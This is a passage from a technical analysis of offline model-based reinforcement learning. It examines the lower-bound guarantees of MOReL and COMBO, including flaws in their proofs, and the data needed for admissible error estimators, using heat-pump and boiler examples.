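The proof uses an intermediate environment that has the true starting states and transitions but still moves to HALT after an unknown pair. J_halt(π) is the return of π in this environment.

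Comparing J_halt with J involves only the real environment, not the model. Each run of the real environment can be paired with a copy that matches it step by step until the policy takes an unknown state-action pair. From then on, the copy's rewards are no higher than the real run's, because HALT gives the lowest possible reward. This is true of every run, so J_halt(π) ≤ J(π). From the moment the copy stops, its return can fall below the real run's by at most the full range of returns, 2R_max/(1 − γ). Discounting that loss by γᵀ gives the hitting-time term.

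The comparison of L with J_halt uses a coupling, a way of drawing the random outcomes of two processes together so that they agree as often as possible. If two distributions are at total variation distance α, a joint draw can make them agree with probability 1 − α. Two runs that start in the same state, one in the model and one in the intermediate environment, are therefore still together after t steps with probability at least (1 − α)ᵗ. Until they separate they earn the same rewards, and afterwards their rewards differ by at most 2R_max per step. The difference in return is at most

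Σ γᵗ [1 − (1 − α)ᵗ] · 2R_max ≤ 2γR_max α/(1 − γ)²

since 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ is at most tα. The runs start in different states with probability D_TV(ρ₀, ρ̂₀), and that can cost the full range of returns. Adding the two allowances gives ε.

### How small α has to be

The starting-state part of ε is modest. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, returns range from −100 to 100, and an error of 0.01 in the starting distribution adds 2 to the slack. This part is zero if the starting distribution is known. The α term, like MOPO's penalty, grows with the square of the effective horizon.

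| α | Slack in the theorem | Slack before the last simplification |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 198 | 99.5 |
| 0.001 | 19.8 | 18.0 |
| 0.0001 | 1.98 | 1.96 |

At α = 0.01, even a policy with the highest possible pessimistic value, 100, is only guaranteed to earn at least −98. The guarantee becomes informative somewhere below α = 0.001.

The last column is the sum in the proof before tα replaces 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ. It equals the exact worst case of Lobel and Parr, rescaled to rewards between −1 and 1, so no proof could lower it. Suppose a running heat pump earns 1 an hour, and the model predicts that it will run forever, but it actually breaks down with probability 0.01 each hour, after which it floods the cellar and earns −1 an hour. The model's error is 0.01, so a perfect detector with α = 0.01 marks every pair as known. No rollout stops, so the pessimistic value is 100, although the true return is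 0.5.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites the same tightness result as a reason to improve the objective that trains the model, since better analysis cannot tighten the bound. For MOReL, a smaller slack requires a more accurate model and data good enough to prove its accuracy. For example, estimating a single probability near one half with a standard error of 0.0001 takes 25 million observations of the same state-action pair. With a fixed dataset, a stricter α mostly turns known pairs into unknown ones.

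The slack is also the same for every policy, so subtracting it doesn't change which policy the planner selects. Inside the known region, MOReL plans exactly as a method without pessimism would. If the alternative to the faulty heat pump were a boiler with a reliable return of 50, MOReL would still pick the pump, at a loss of 49.5. Stopping rollouts keeps the planner from exploiting the model's errors outside the known region, but the only protection inside it is a small α.

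### What stopping costs

The term [2R_max/(1 − γ)] E[γᵀ] limits how much value a policy can lose because its rollouts stop. With the same γ and R_max, a policy that takes an unknown pair at its first step may lose 200, the whole span of returns. The term falls to 73 if the policy first does so after 100 steps and to 1.3 after 500, so unknown pairs reached late have little effect. T is defined in the real environment, so an offline user can't observe it for a new policy.

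Corollary 2 turns the two inequalities into a suboptimality bound for the policy π_out that MOReL returns:

J(π*) − J(π_out) ≤ ε_plan + 2ε + [2R_max/(1 − γ)] E[γᵀ]

where T is now the hitting time of the optimal policy π*. The slack appears twice because the model may overrate π_out and underrate π*. Kidambi and colleagues state the corollary for π*, but the same proof works for any comparison policy.

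The hitting time T is also related to occupancy. If d(U) is the discounted share of time a policy spends at unknown state-action pairs, then E[γᵀ] ≤ d(U)/(1 − γ). The hitting time can give a much tighter bound because it depends only on the first visit to an unknown pair. For a policy that enters the unknown region at step 500 and stays there, the hitting-time term is 1.3, while the version with d(U) gives 131.

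### How much data the improvement guarantee needs

Lemma 3 applies the corollary to the behaviour policy π_b. It assumes n trajectories drawn independently with π_b from the true starting distribution. It also assumes positive minimum values for three quantities: ρ_min, the smallest non-zero starting probability; p_min, the smallest non-zero transition probability; and d_min, the smallest non-zero share of discounted time that π_b spends at any pair. If

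n ≥ (C/d_min²) log(1/(δ d_min))

for a large enough constant C, then with probability at least 1 − Cδ the learned policy satisfies J(π_out) ≥ J(π_b) − ε_plan − ε_n. The sampling error ε_n shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

With that many trajectories, every state-action pair that π_b visits appears often enough for the detector to mark it as known, even though the tolerance shrinks as n grows. The behaviour policy then never reaches HALT, so its hitting-time term is zero. The lemma also bounds the loss against π*, but that bound keeps its hitting-time term however large the dataset becomes.

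The required amount of data is enormous. The part of ε_n that comes from the transitions is

[4CγR_max/((1 − γ)² p_min)] · √[log(1/(δ p_min d_min))/(d_min n)]

With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1, p_min = 0.1, d_min = 0.001, δ = 0.01 and C = 1, the condition on n requires about 11.5 million trajectories. The choice of C is an assumption, since the paper says only that it must be large enough. With that many trajectories, the expression above is about 13,700, while the range of returns is 200. Reducing the expression to 2 takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ trajectories. The lemma shows that the learned policy improves on π_b given enough data, but it can't guarantee improvement from a dataset of realistic size. It also doesn't cover the simulated robots in the paper's experiments, because with continuous states there is generally no smallest non-zero probability.

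### A loss that no offline method can avoid

MOReL may do much worse than the optimal policy when that policy leaves the known region. This does not show that the stopping rule is too harsh, because in Proposition 4 Kidambi and colleagues construct an environment where every offline algorithm has a loss of a similar order.

The environment is a chain of k + 1 states with three actions in each. The only reward is 1, for taking action a₁ in the last state, which keeps the agent there. The optimal policy takes a₁ everywhere. Most runs start in the last state, but a few start in state 1 and have to travel the whole chain. The dataset covers a₁ in state 1, which leads to state 2; a₂ in state 2, which leads back to state 1; and a₁ in the last state. It contains no transitions from state 2 to state 3 or along the rest of the chain. For any learning rule, the actions can be labelled so that the learned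 policy takes time exponential in k to reach the end.

Let m be a limit on the discounted share of time that the optimal policy spends at pairs missing from the dataset. Proposition 4 states that, for γ of at least 0.95 and m up to (1 − γ)/log(1/(1 − γ)), any policy learned from the data may lose at least

R_max m/[4(1 − γ)² log(1/(1 − γ))]

If MOReL has unlimited data and a perfect planner, and the unknown pairs are all missing from the data, Lemma 3 limits its loss to 2R_max m/(1 − γ)². The paper calls MOReL nearly minimax optimal because this limit is within a constant and a logarithmic factor of the loss that no method can avoid in the worst case.

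The proof needs two repairs. The chain has length k = 10 log(1/(1 − γ)), which lets the optimal policy spend up to about 10m of its time at missing pairs, not m. The last step also holds only for γ above about 0.989. Starting in state 1 a tenth as often fixes the first problem and divides the guaranteed loss by ten, which changes the bound's constant but not its order. At γ = 0.99 and the largest m allowed, about 0.002, the repaired bound guarantees a loss of 0.12, while the upper limit for MOReL is 43. "Nearly optimal" refers to how the loss grows with the horizon and the missing coverage, not to how close these two numbers are.

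The chain also lacks structure by design. If a₁ moved the agent forward in the same way in every state, a model with suitable built-in knowledge could learn this from state 1 alone. The detector could then mark later pairs as known even though the data don't contain them. This is why Kidambi and colleagues state their bounds in terms of unknown pairs instead of missing ones. They treat the unknown pairs as a subset of the missing ones, which holds only once every recorded pair has enough data, because a pair that appears once in the log is not missing but is still hardly known.

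### Stopping compared with a penalty

The earlier choice between a boiler worth 4.5 and an untried heat pump whose value under the model is 9 shows how the two kinds of pessimism differ. Rewards in that example lie between 0 and 1, so HALT can give a reward of 0 each hour, and a stopped rollout of the heat pump is worth 0. Suppose MOPO and MOReL use the same estimate of the model's error, and the detector marks the heat pump as known if the estimate is at most α.

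| Pump works with probability | Estimated error | True return | MOPO's penalised value | MOReL, α = 0.05 | MOReL, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 (correct) | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 (too low) | 3.6 | 8.1 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 (correct) | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 | 9 |

When the estimate is too low, MOPO picks the heat pump, but MOReL with α = 0.05 still rejects it. Stopping works as long as the estimate falls on the correct side of the threshold, whereas the size of a penalty depends on the size of the estimate. When the pump is good, however, this strict threshold makes MOReL lose 3.6 of return that MOPO would get. MOReL with the looser α = 0.2 chooses correctly in that case but fails when the estimate is too low, because it deducts nothing for a known pair.

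Stopping gives the better bound when nothing is known about a state-action pair. The only safe value of u is then 1, so MOPO subtracts the full difference between the highest and lowest returns from the predicted future return. The result is at most the lowest possible return, and usually less, whereas HALT assigns exactly the lowest return. Within the known region, an accurate penalty gives the better bound because it penalizes a policy only for the errors it encounters, while MOReL's slack allows for an error of α at every step.

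The preprint *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* combines the two devices. It trains a model that gives each possible next state a score, called an energy, which is low for plausible states. The algorithm stops a rollout when the energy is too high and otherwise penalises disagreement between several such models. On three D4RL datasets, each from a half-trained policy, the full method scored 107.0 for the hopping robot, 92.7 for the walking one and 76.9 for the running one. The scores fell to 93.5, 89.5 and 73.6 without stopping, and to 69.3, 66.0 and 54.9 without the penalty. Errors inside the trusted region evidently still did harm, which fits the analysis of the α term. The comparison is weaker evidence about MOReL, because this method gives a stopped rollout a much milder value than HALT does.

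### What a stopped rollout should be worth

In the 2026 method, a stopped rollout enters a final state where the reward is always 0. This is pessimistic only if returns cannot be negative. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, also assign 0 to state-action pairs that the data cover poorly and call it "the most pessimistic estimate". Their choice is justified because they assume that all values lie between 0 and some maximum. The 2026 preprint assumes only that rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, which allows negative returns.

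Its Lemma C.2 claims that the value with stopping never exceeds the true value. The proof bounds the absolute size of the rewards lost by stopping, but it doesn't show that they are non-negative. If every reward is −1 and γ = 0.99, a policy that immediately takes an unknown state-action pair has a value of −1 with stopping, which exceeds its true value of −100. The proof also assumes the model is exact until the rollout stops, so it has no counterpart to MOReL's α term.

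The preprint's main result, Theorem 4.3, bounds suboptimality rather than giving a lower bound on return. Its proof subtracts the largest possible value in the unknown region, but the algorithm only replaces the future there with 0. With negative rewards, this difference makes the theorem false for that algorithm. Suppose a house's boiler earns −0.5 an hour because of its fuel bill, and the model predicts it perfectly. An untried setting would earn −1 an hour forever. The boiler is worth −50 and the untried setting −100, but with a stopping value of 0, the algorithm values the untried setting at −1 and chooses it. The optimal policy never meets an unknown pair or an uncertain prediction, so the theorem's bound on the loss is 0, while the actual loss is 50. With HALT, the untried setting would be worth −100 and the planner would keep the boiler.

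To keep training stable, the implementation also prevents the estimated value of the next state from falling below 0. This is harmless where true values are non-negative, but it removes the pessimism where they are negative. Negative returns do occur on standard benchmarks. Kidambi and colleagues report that the algorithm SAC, trained offline to control a four-legged robot, ended with returns between −911 and −1,498 on four of five datasets.

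The same mistake also occurs outside offline learning. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) points out that a value of 0 after termination is an overestimate when rewards are always negative, which leads an agent to end its task early, even by failing. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests, includes one for bias towards ending early. The agent can move back and forth between two states or end the episode, with every reward +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm with this bias does well in the negative version and badly in the positive one.

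A stopping value at the bottom of the scale instead gives the agent a strong incentive to stay where it has data. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained offline algorithms on data whose rewards they had replaced with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. The resulting policies often did much better than the policy that had collected the data. They attribute this to the incentive created by pessimism, combined with datasets in which staying within the data happens to be good behaviour. They prove that MOReL also creates this incentive, although their experiments used other methods. A pessimistic agent's good score may therefore be due as much to the penalty for leaving the data as to the rewards it was meant to maximise.

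Whether stopping a rollout gives a lower bound depends on the value assigned to the unfinished part. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) also stops rollouts when the model's uncertainty passes a threshold, but it does so without a penalty, to let rollouts run for as long as they remain reliable.

MOReL's experiments depart from the theorem in how they penalize entering an unknown region. Kidambi and colleagues end the rollout with a single negative reward, the lowest reward in the dataset minus an amount chosen from 30, 50, 100 and 200. For the hopping robot, they subtract 50. At γ = 0.99, this single reward is as bad as the worst possible future only if no reward is below about −0.5. The lowest reward in the dataset may also be higher than the lowest in the environment, since the data may not include the worst outcomes.

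## Does COMBO obtain a lower bound without measuring model error?

MOPO and MOReL both need a measure of the model's error at individual state-action pairs, but COMBO does not. It lowers the estimated value of pairs that are more frequent in the policy's model rollouts than in the dataset, and raises the value of pairs that are less frequent. *COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) argues that this is enough for a lower bound, and that it avoids the earlier methods' reliance on neural networks' uncertainty estimates, which are often unreliable. The bound covers less than MOPO's, and one step of its proof does not hold in general.

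### From CQL to COMBO

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a critic, a function Q(s,a) that estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy π afterwards. Its average over starting states and π's first actions estimates J(π). Training repeats an update called a Bellman backup, which sets the estimate for a state-action pair to the reward plus γ times the current estimate for the next state and the action π takes there. Offline, the dataset may not contain the action π takes in the next state. If the critic overestimates the return from that action, later backups carry the error to earlier states.

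Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, counter this without a dynamics model. At the states in the dataset, their algorithm, CQL, pushes down the values of the actions π would take and pushes up the values of the recorded actions, while still fitting the backups. If the critic is a table with one entry per pair, this amounts to subtracting

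β [ π(a|s)/π_b(a|s) − 1 ]

at every backup, where β sets the strength of the pessimism. For actions that π takes less often than the behaviour policy π_b, the subtracted amount is negative, so it is a bonus. Averaged over π's own actions, however, it is never negative. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies this average, without β, as the Pearson χ² divergence between the two policies, which is zero only if they agree. If the old thermostat chose two boiler settings with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the new policy chooses them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is 2.25.

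CQL's bound therefore applies to each state separately. Theorem 3.2 of the CQL paper gives a threshold for β, which is essentially the sampling error divided by the divergence. When β exceeds this threshold, the estimated value of π is at most the true value at every state in the dataset, with high probability. Without sampling error, any positive β is enough for the bound to hold. For simplicity, the derivation assumes the data contain every action at every recorded state.

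CQL learns only about recorded states, which can make it too cautious. COMBO adds simulated ones. Let d(s,a) be the share of the dataset that a pair makes up, and let ρ(s,a) be the occupancy of π in the model, multiplied by 1 − γ so that it sums to 1. A fraction f of the training examples comes from the dataset and the rest from rollouts, so pairs appear in training with frequency d_f = f·d + (1 − f)·ρ. The critic minimises

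β ( E_ρ[Q] − E_d[Q] ) + ½ E_{d_f}[ (Q − backup)² ]

The first part lowers the critic's values on model rollouts and raises them on the dataset, and the second fits the critic to Bellman backups on a mixture of the two. COMBO then updates the policy to favour actions with high critic values, and repeats the process.

### The penalty at each pair

For a table, setting the derivative of this objective to zero at each pair gives β(ρ − d) + d_f (Q − backup) = 0, or

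new Q(s,a) = backup − β [ρ(s,a) − d(s,a)] / d_f(s,a)

At a pair outside the data, d is 0 and d_f is (1 − f)ρ, so the penalty is β/(1 − f), its maximum. At a pair in the data that the policy never reaches in the model, ρ is 0 and d_f is f·d, so the critic adds a bonus of β/f. Where ρ and d are equal, the adjustment is zero. With f = 0.5, the adjustment ranges from a penalty of 2β to a bonus of 2β.

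This formula does not include the model's accuracy. All pairs outside the data get the same penalty, regardless of how well the model predicts them or how often the policy visits them. *Exploiting Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Unseen State Augmentations* (2023) notes that the penalty would also apply to unseen states found by means other than COMBO's rollouts.

In the earlier choice between a boiler and an untried heat pump, suppose every record concerns the boiler, γ is 0.9 and f is 0.5. A policy that picks the heat pump is outside the data from its first step, so the penalty is 2β at every step, or 20β in total. The model predicts a return of 9 for this policy, so the critic's estimate is 9 − 20β. For the boiler, ρ = d and the estimate is 4.5, the true return.

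| β | Estimate for the heat pump | Lower bound if it works with probability 0.4 (return 3.6)? | Lower bound if it works with probability 0.9 (return 8.1)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 8.2 | no | no |
| 0.1 | 7 | no | yes |
| 0.25 | 4 | no | yes |
| 0.3 | 3 | yes | yes |

The bound holds when β is at least 0.27 for the bad pump and at least 0.045 for the good one. Nothing in the data distinguishes the two pumps, so a cautious owner must use at least 0.27. The estimate is then at most 3.6, and the owner keeps the boiler even if the pump is good. MOPO could avoid this with a better error estimate for the good pump, but COMBO can only adjust β.

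The example also shows that the bonus can raise an estimate above the true value. The running boiler is a recorded pair that the heat pump policy never reaches. When the critic evaluates that policy, it estimates the pair's value as 5 + 20β, although the true value is 5. At β = 0.3, the estimate is 11, which is more than any policy can earn in that environment.

### What the first proposition claims

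Proposition 4.1 of the COMBO paper states that, for large enough β, the critic's average over starting states and the policy's first actions is at most J(π). With an appropriate f, a small β suffices if the sampling error or the model's bias is small. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions and a critic that can store a separate value for every state-action pair. They also assume that, with high probability, recorded rewards and transition frequencies differ from the true ones by at most a constant divided by the square root of the number of records. For pairs without records, the proofs replace the count of zero with a small positive number to keep the bounds finite.

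The guarantee does not cover individual states. Yu, Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this in their appendix, where they show that the average penalty under the data distribution is negative whenever ρ and d differ. COMBO must therefore give a bonus at some recorded pairs, as it does for the running boiler. They are less careful in their introduction, where they call the learned Q-function a lower bound on the true one without restricting the claim to starting states. *Offline Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) chose COMBO partly because it considered the learned Q-function "a tight lower bound of the real one", which is more than the proposition establishes.

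Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, correctly describe the result as a bound on the average over starting states. They say their own method, which penalises unfamiliar states instead of state-action pairs, gives the same kind of bound for a wider choice of state distributions. Their theorem also specifies two things that COMBO's proposition leaves vague: a threshold for the penalty weight, and the requirement that the data cover every state in the distribution over which the bound averages.

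A lower bound that holds on average over starting states is enough to evaluate a finished policy, because J(π) is the policy's average value over those states. The bound is less helpful during training, when the algorithm compares actions at individual states and some of the values it compares are too high.

### What "large enough" hides

The argument for Proposition 4.1 rests on the expected penalty under the policy's own occupancy in the model:

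ν(ρ,f) = Σ ρ(s,a) [ρ(s,a) − d(s,a)] / d_f(s,a)

Yu, Kumar and colleagues prove that ν is never negative and grows with f. A quick way to see the first part is to note that ρ − d_f = f(ρ − d) and that the average of (ρ − d)/d_f under d_f is zero. Subtracting that zero from ν leaves

ν(ρ,f) = f Σ [ρ(s,a) − d(s,a)]² / d_f(s,a)

which is a sum of squares. It is zero only if ρ = d or f = 0.

By the paper's reasoning, COMBO deducts βν/(1 − γ) from the estimated return, and this deduction must be at least E, the total amount by which model and sampling errors could inflate the estimate. So β must be at least (1 − γ)E/ν. Suppose there are only two state-action pairs, the data distribution is d = (0.8, 0.2), f = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and E = 1.

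| Occupancy in the model, ρ | ν | Smallest sufficient β |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| (0.75, 0.25) | 0.0072 | 14 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0 | none |

The second policy needs a β a hundred times as large as the first for the same error, because it stays much closer to the data and ν shrinks with the square of the difference between ρ and d. A policy close to the data will usually have a smaller E too, but E need not shrink to zero. Even if ρ = d, the recorded transitions may have been more favorable than average, or the learned rewards may be too high, and no β can correct for either.

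A single β may therefore fail to give a lower bound for all policies at once, although an optimiser needs one that does. The resulting overestimate is modest if the model and the data are good near the behaviour policy, but the proposition does not bound its size.

Choosing a β that guarantees a lower bound thus requires a bound on the total error E. This is simpler than MOPO's requirement, because a single number replaces the function u(s,a). COMBO can run without that number, but its guarantee requires it. Someone who doesn't know E can't tell whether a given β is large enough, even if training with that β gives a good result. Yu, Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the required β "may be quite large", and in practice they choose β by a rule that uses only the offline data and does not estimate E.

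For the same β, the expected penalty also weakens as f falls and COMBO relies more on the model. For the first policy in the table, ν is 1.68 at f = 0.9, 0.72 at f = 0.5 and 0.19 at f = 0.1.

The result that ν is never negative also requires π itself to generate the rollouts. The COMBO paper allows another policy, such as one that acts at random, to generate the simulated half of the training data, but its lemma doesn't cover that case. If the other policy's occupancy were (0.5, 0.5), the training mixture would be (0.65, 0.35), and ν for the policy with ρ = (0.75, 0.25) would be −0.022, so raising β would raise the estimate.

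### A step in the proof that fails

The proof writes the Bellman backup as the model's backup plus f times a correction, which is the difference between the backups under recorded and simulated transitions. It then repeats the model's backup until the values converge. This gives the return in the model, minus the penalty βν/(1 − γ), plus the sum of the corrections. The paper calls this sum "terms independent of β" and concludes that the penalty must outweigh it when β is large enough.

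The corrections depend on β because each is a difference in transition probabilities multiplied by the critic's current values, which contain every penalty and bonus from earlier backups. The paper's bound on the corrections assumes that no value exceeds R_max/(1 − γ) in magnitude. The running boiler already breaks that assumption, since its estimate is 11 and the limit is 10. The check that follows is not a published correction, and Chen and colleagues restate COMBO's bound without questioning this step.

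To avoid the problem, one can solve for the final values directly. At a given pair, the share of training examples that come from the dataset is w = f·d/d_f. The least-squares fit averages over these examples, so the critic behaves as if the next state came from

P_w = w · P̄ + (1 − w) · P̂

where P̄ contains the recorded frequencies and P̂ is the model. (The paper's proofs use f in place of w at every pair. This cannot be right outside the data, where there are no recorded transitions to mix in.) The final critic is then exactly the value function of π in an MDP with transitions P_w and the penalised rewards. Its average over starting states is

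L(π) = J_w(π) − [β/(1 − γ)] Σ ρ_w(s,a) [ρ(s,a) − d(s,a)] / d_f(s,a)

J_w(π) is the return in the mixed MDP without penalties, and ρ_w is the normalised occupancy in that MDP. The sum resembles ν but weights the penalties by ρ_w instead of ρ. Since COMBO applies bonuses as well as penalties, the sum and ν can have different signs.

A variation on the heat pump shows that this can defeat the bound completely. Suppose the previous owner always chose the heat pump and left unlimited records, in which it worked 40 per cent of the time. The policy under evaluation does the same. The model wrongly predicts that the pump always works. With γ = 0.9 and f = 0.5, the frequencies and penalties are:

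| Pair | Data, d | Model, ρ | Mixture, d_f | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the pump | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Working pump | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.857β |
| Broken pump | 0.54 | 0 | 0.27 | −2β |

Here ν is 0.77, so the proof predicts a deduction of 7.7β. But the critic values a working pump at 10 − 8.57β and a broken one at 20β. Half the examples of the first transition come from the records and half from the model, so the critic expects the pump to work with probability 0.7. Its estimate at the start is

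0.9 × [ 0.7 × (10 − 8.57β) + 0.3 × 20β ] = 6.3

The terms in β cancel, so the estimate exceeds the true return of 3.6 by 2.7 for every β, even though the example has finitely many states, a tabular critic and no sampling error. Proposition 4.1 sets no limit on the model's error, so it is false as stated.

The same cancellation occurs whenever π is the behaviour policy and the data are unlimited. In that case, d is the policy's real occupancy, and the critic's training mixture contains each pair as often as the mixed MDP would produce it, so ρ_w = d_f. The sum then reduces to Σ(ρ − d) = 1 − 1 = 0, and COMBO's estimate equals the return in the mixed MDP, whatever β is and however wrong the model is.

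CQL's penalty does not have this weakness. Its average over π's actions is non-negative at every recorded state, so the total cannot become a bonus however those states are weighted. COMBO gives up this property to be less pessimistic on the data.

The conclusion of Proposition 4.1 can still hold under extra conditions. If the model reproduces the recorded frequencies at every recorded pair, then P_w = P̂, ρ_w = ρ and the expected penalty is exactly ν. A model fitted by counting does this, but a neural network that predicts a single bell curve generally doesn't, because it can't represent two separate outcomes such as a working and a broken pump.

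Exact agreement isn't necessary. The adjustments span a range of β/[f(1 − f)], so the expected penalty in the mixed MDP stays positive if

total variation distance between ρ_w and ρ < f(1 − f) ν

With f = 0.5, the two occupancies may differ by up to 0.18 when ν is 0.72, but only by 0.0018 when ν is 0.0072. In the heat pump example they differ by 0.27, which exceeds the limit of 0.19. Even where the condition holds, β has to outweigh the error J_w(π) − J(π), so obtaining the lower bound still requires knowing E.

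Another repair is to take the next state from the model at recorded pairs as well. The estimate for the heat pump then becomes 9 − 7.7β, which is a lower bound when β is at least 0.7. However, the critic no longer learns directly from the recorded transitions, and the estimate contains the model's full error before the penalty is applied.

For the untried heat pump, by contrast, the original argument holds unchanged. The policy never visits a recorded pair, so the critic relies on the model alone and ρ_w = ρ. COMBO's penalty is most reliable for policies that leave the data entirely, and problems arise where recorded and simulated transitions overlap and disagree.

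Kargar and Kyrki (2024) build such disagreement into *COSBO*, which keeps COMBO's critic but replaces the learned model with an imperfect simulator. In the simulator, a robot has, for example, half its real mass or 1.5 times its real length. They claim a tighter lower bound than COMBO's but offer no theorem. Their evidence is that the resulting policies scored better than COMBO's on two simulated robots, which doesn't test whether the critic's values lie below the true returns.

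### Is COMBO less pessimistic than CQL?

A looser grip on the recorded states is part of COMBO's appeal. Proposition 4.2 compares the two critics' average values over the states in the dataset, with actions chosen by π. COMBO's average is at least as high as CQL's if

E_ρ[ π(a|s)/π_b(a|s) ] ≤ E_data[ π(a|s)/π_b(a|s) ]

The left side uses states from model rollouts, and the right side uses states from the dataset. π chooses the actions on both sides, so each side equals 1 plus the average divergence between π and the behaviour policy over its states. The condition thus requires π's rollouts to be weighted towards states where π acts much like the behaviour policy.

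Suppose the new heating policy copies the old thermostat on mild days but swaps its probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in frost, which gives a divergence of 2.25 there. Half the records are from frost, so CQL's average penalty is 1.125β. If frost makes up 20 per cent of the policy's time in the model, COMBO's average penalty is 0.45β. If it makes up 80 per cent, COMBO's penalty is 1.8β, which makes COMBO more pessimistic than CQL.

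Yu, Kumar and colleagues expect the condition to hold in practice because rollouts should consist mostly of unfamiliar states, leaving the recorded ones without a penalty. That is a plausible reason for COMBO to be less pessimistic about recorded states, but it doesn't bear on the condition, which concerns how far π departs from π_b. Also, π_b is unknown for states outside the data.

The proof is also narrower than the proposition. It covers only f = 1, where the critic learns from no simulated transitions and the penalty at a state-action pair outside the data is infinite. The COMBO paper says that a similar condition exists for other values of f, but omits it as hard to interpret. For CQL, the paper subtracts the penalty once from the true value, whereas Theorem 3.2 of the CQL paper accumulates it over all future steps. The comparison is therefore between the penalties of a single backup.

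### Safe improvement

The last of the three propositions concerns the learned policy, π̂. Proposition 4.3 assumes that β is sufficiently large and that the expected penalty ν of π̂ exceeds that of the behaviour policy by at least some C > 0. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π̂) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ

where ζ is the sum of a sampling term and a model term, minus βC/(1 − γ). The sampling term is proportional to f. It shrinks as the number of records grows and increases with the divergence between π̂ and π_b. The model term is

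[4γ(1 − f)R_max/(1 − γ)²] · D

where D is the total variation distance between the model and the true dynamics. A negative ζ means that π̂ is strictly better than the behaviour policy.

This result is the paper's main theoretical argument for combining the two kinds of data. When records are scarce but the model is good, a small f reduces the sampling term, and when the dynamics are hard to learn, a large f reduces the model term. A method that uses only one source cannot make this adjustment. The paper also defends the assumption about C on the grounds that the model is trained on the behaviour policy's data, so that policy's occupancy in the model should be close to d and its ν small. A policy that tries other actions should have a larger ν. The paper describes choosing f according to the model's error as a challenge for future work.

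The model term depends on the model error D, the quantity that COMBO was meant to avoid. With f = 0.5, this term equals the α term in MOReL's slack, with D in place of α. At γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, an error of D = 0.01 therefore adds 198 to ζ, when returns span a range of 200. The algorithm never computes D, but computing ζ requires a bound on D.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues reply that a large β makes the last term big enough to offset the other two, but that term is bounded however large β is. Their proof assumes that π̂ maximises its return in the mixed MDP minus βν/(1 − γ), so βC/(1 − γ) can't exceed the improvement of π̂ over π_b in the mixed MDP, which is at most the range of returns. C therefore can't exceed 2R_max/β. Doubling β halves the largest possible C, because a stronger penalty pushes the optimised policy back towards the data. With D = 0.01, the proposition could guarantee an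 improvement only if π̂ gained more than 198 out of a possible 200 in the mixed MDP, even with no sampling error.

The objective in this proof also weights the penalties by ρ, as ν does, rather than by ρ_w. The critic's final values therefore represent this objective only if the model agrees with the records. An algorithm that computed ν separately and subtracted it from the return would match the proof, but COMBO trains its critic on the mixture.

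The experimental case is stronger than the theoretical one. On a task where a running robot had to learn to jump using data that rewarded only running, COMBO had an average return of 5,309, against 4,017 for MOPO, 3,229 for MOReL and 741 for CQL. A robot arm that had to close a door, using data from policies trained to open it, succeeded 98 per cent of the time with COMBO and 66 per cent with MOPO, the next best. On nine of the twelve standard D4RL datasets, COMBO scored highest among the offline reinforcement learning methods. These results support the claim that useful pessimism doesn't require an error estimate for every state-action pair, but they measure the quality of the policies, not whether the critic's values lie below the true returns.

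## When can an admissible error estimator be proved to exist?

The guarantees of MOPO, MOReL and COMBO all depend on a bound on the model's error. MOPO uses an admissible error estimator u(s,a), which must bound the error at every state-action pair. If there are finitely many states, we can prove from data that a useful estimator exists, though the number of records required grows quickly with the horizon. With continuous states, the proof also needs an assumption about the environment that we cannot verify from the data.

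### Counting visits

Suppose there are S states and the log contains n visits to some state-action pair, each followed by an independent draw of the next state. The model estimates the probabilities by counting. An inequality due to Weissman and colleagues limits the chance that the estimate is far off:

Pr( ‖P̂ − P‖₁ ≥ ε ) ≤ (2^S − 2) · exp(−nε²/2)

Here ‖P̂ − P‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation distance.

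The bound has a short proof. Total variation is the largest error in the probability of any set of next states. There are 2^S such sets, and the estimate is always right for the empty set and the full one. For any other set, the estimate is the share of the n visits that ended in it. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the probability that this share is too high by ε/2 or more is at most exp(−nε²/2). Adding up these probabilities over the other 2^S − 2 sets (a union bound) gives the result. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) also uses Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound.

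A second union bound, over the pairs, makes the limits hold everywhere at once. *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (2015) gives the combined form. With A actions and N(s,a) visits to each pair, the following is an admissible error estimator with probability at least 1 − δ:

u(s,a) = ½ √[ (2/N(s,a)) · log( SA(2^S − 2)/δ ) ]

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the dataset, u is large enough at every state-action pair, so MOPO's lower bound holds for every policy. Otherwise, u is too small at one or more pairs and the bound may fail.

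If there are 100 states with four actions each, or 400 state-action pairs, and the required confidence is 95 per cent, the logarithm is 78.3. MOPO's coefficient λ is 99 when rewards are between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99.

| Visits to every pair | Bound on total variation | Penalty per step |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.99 | 98 |
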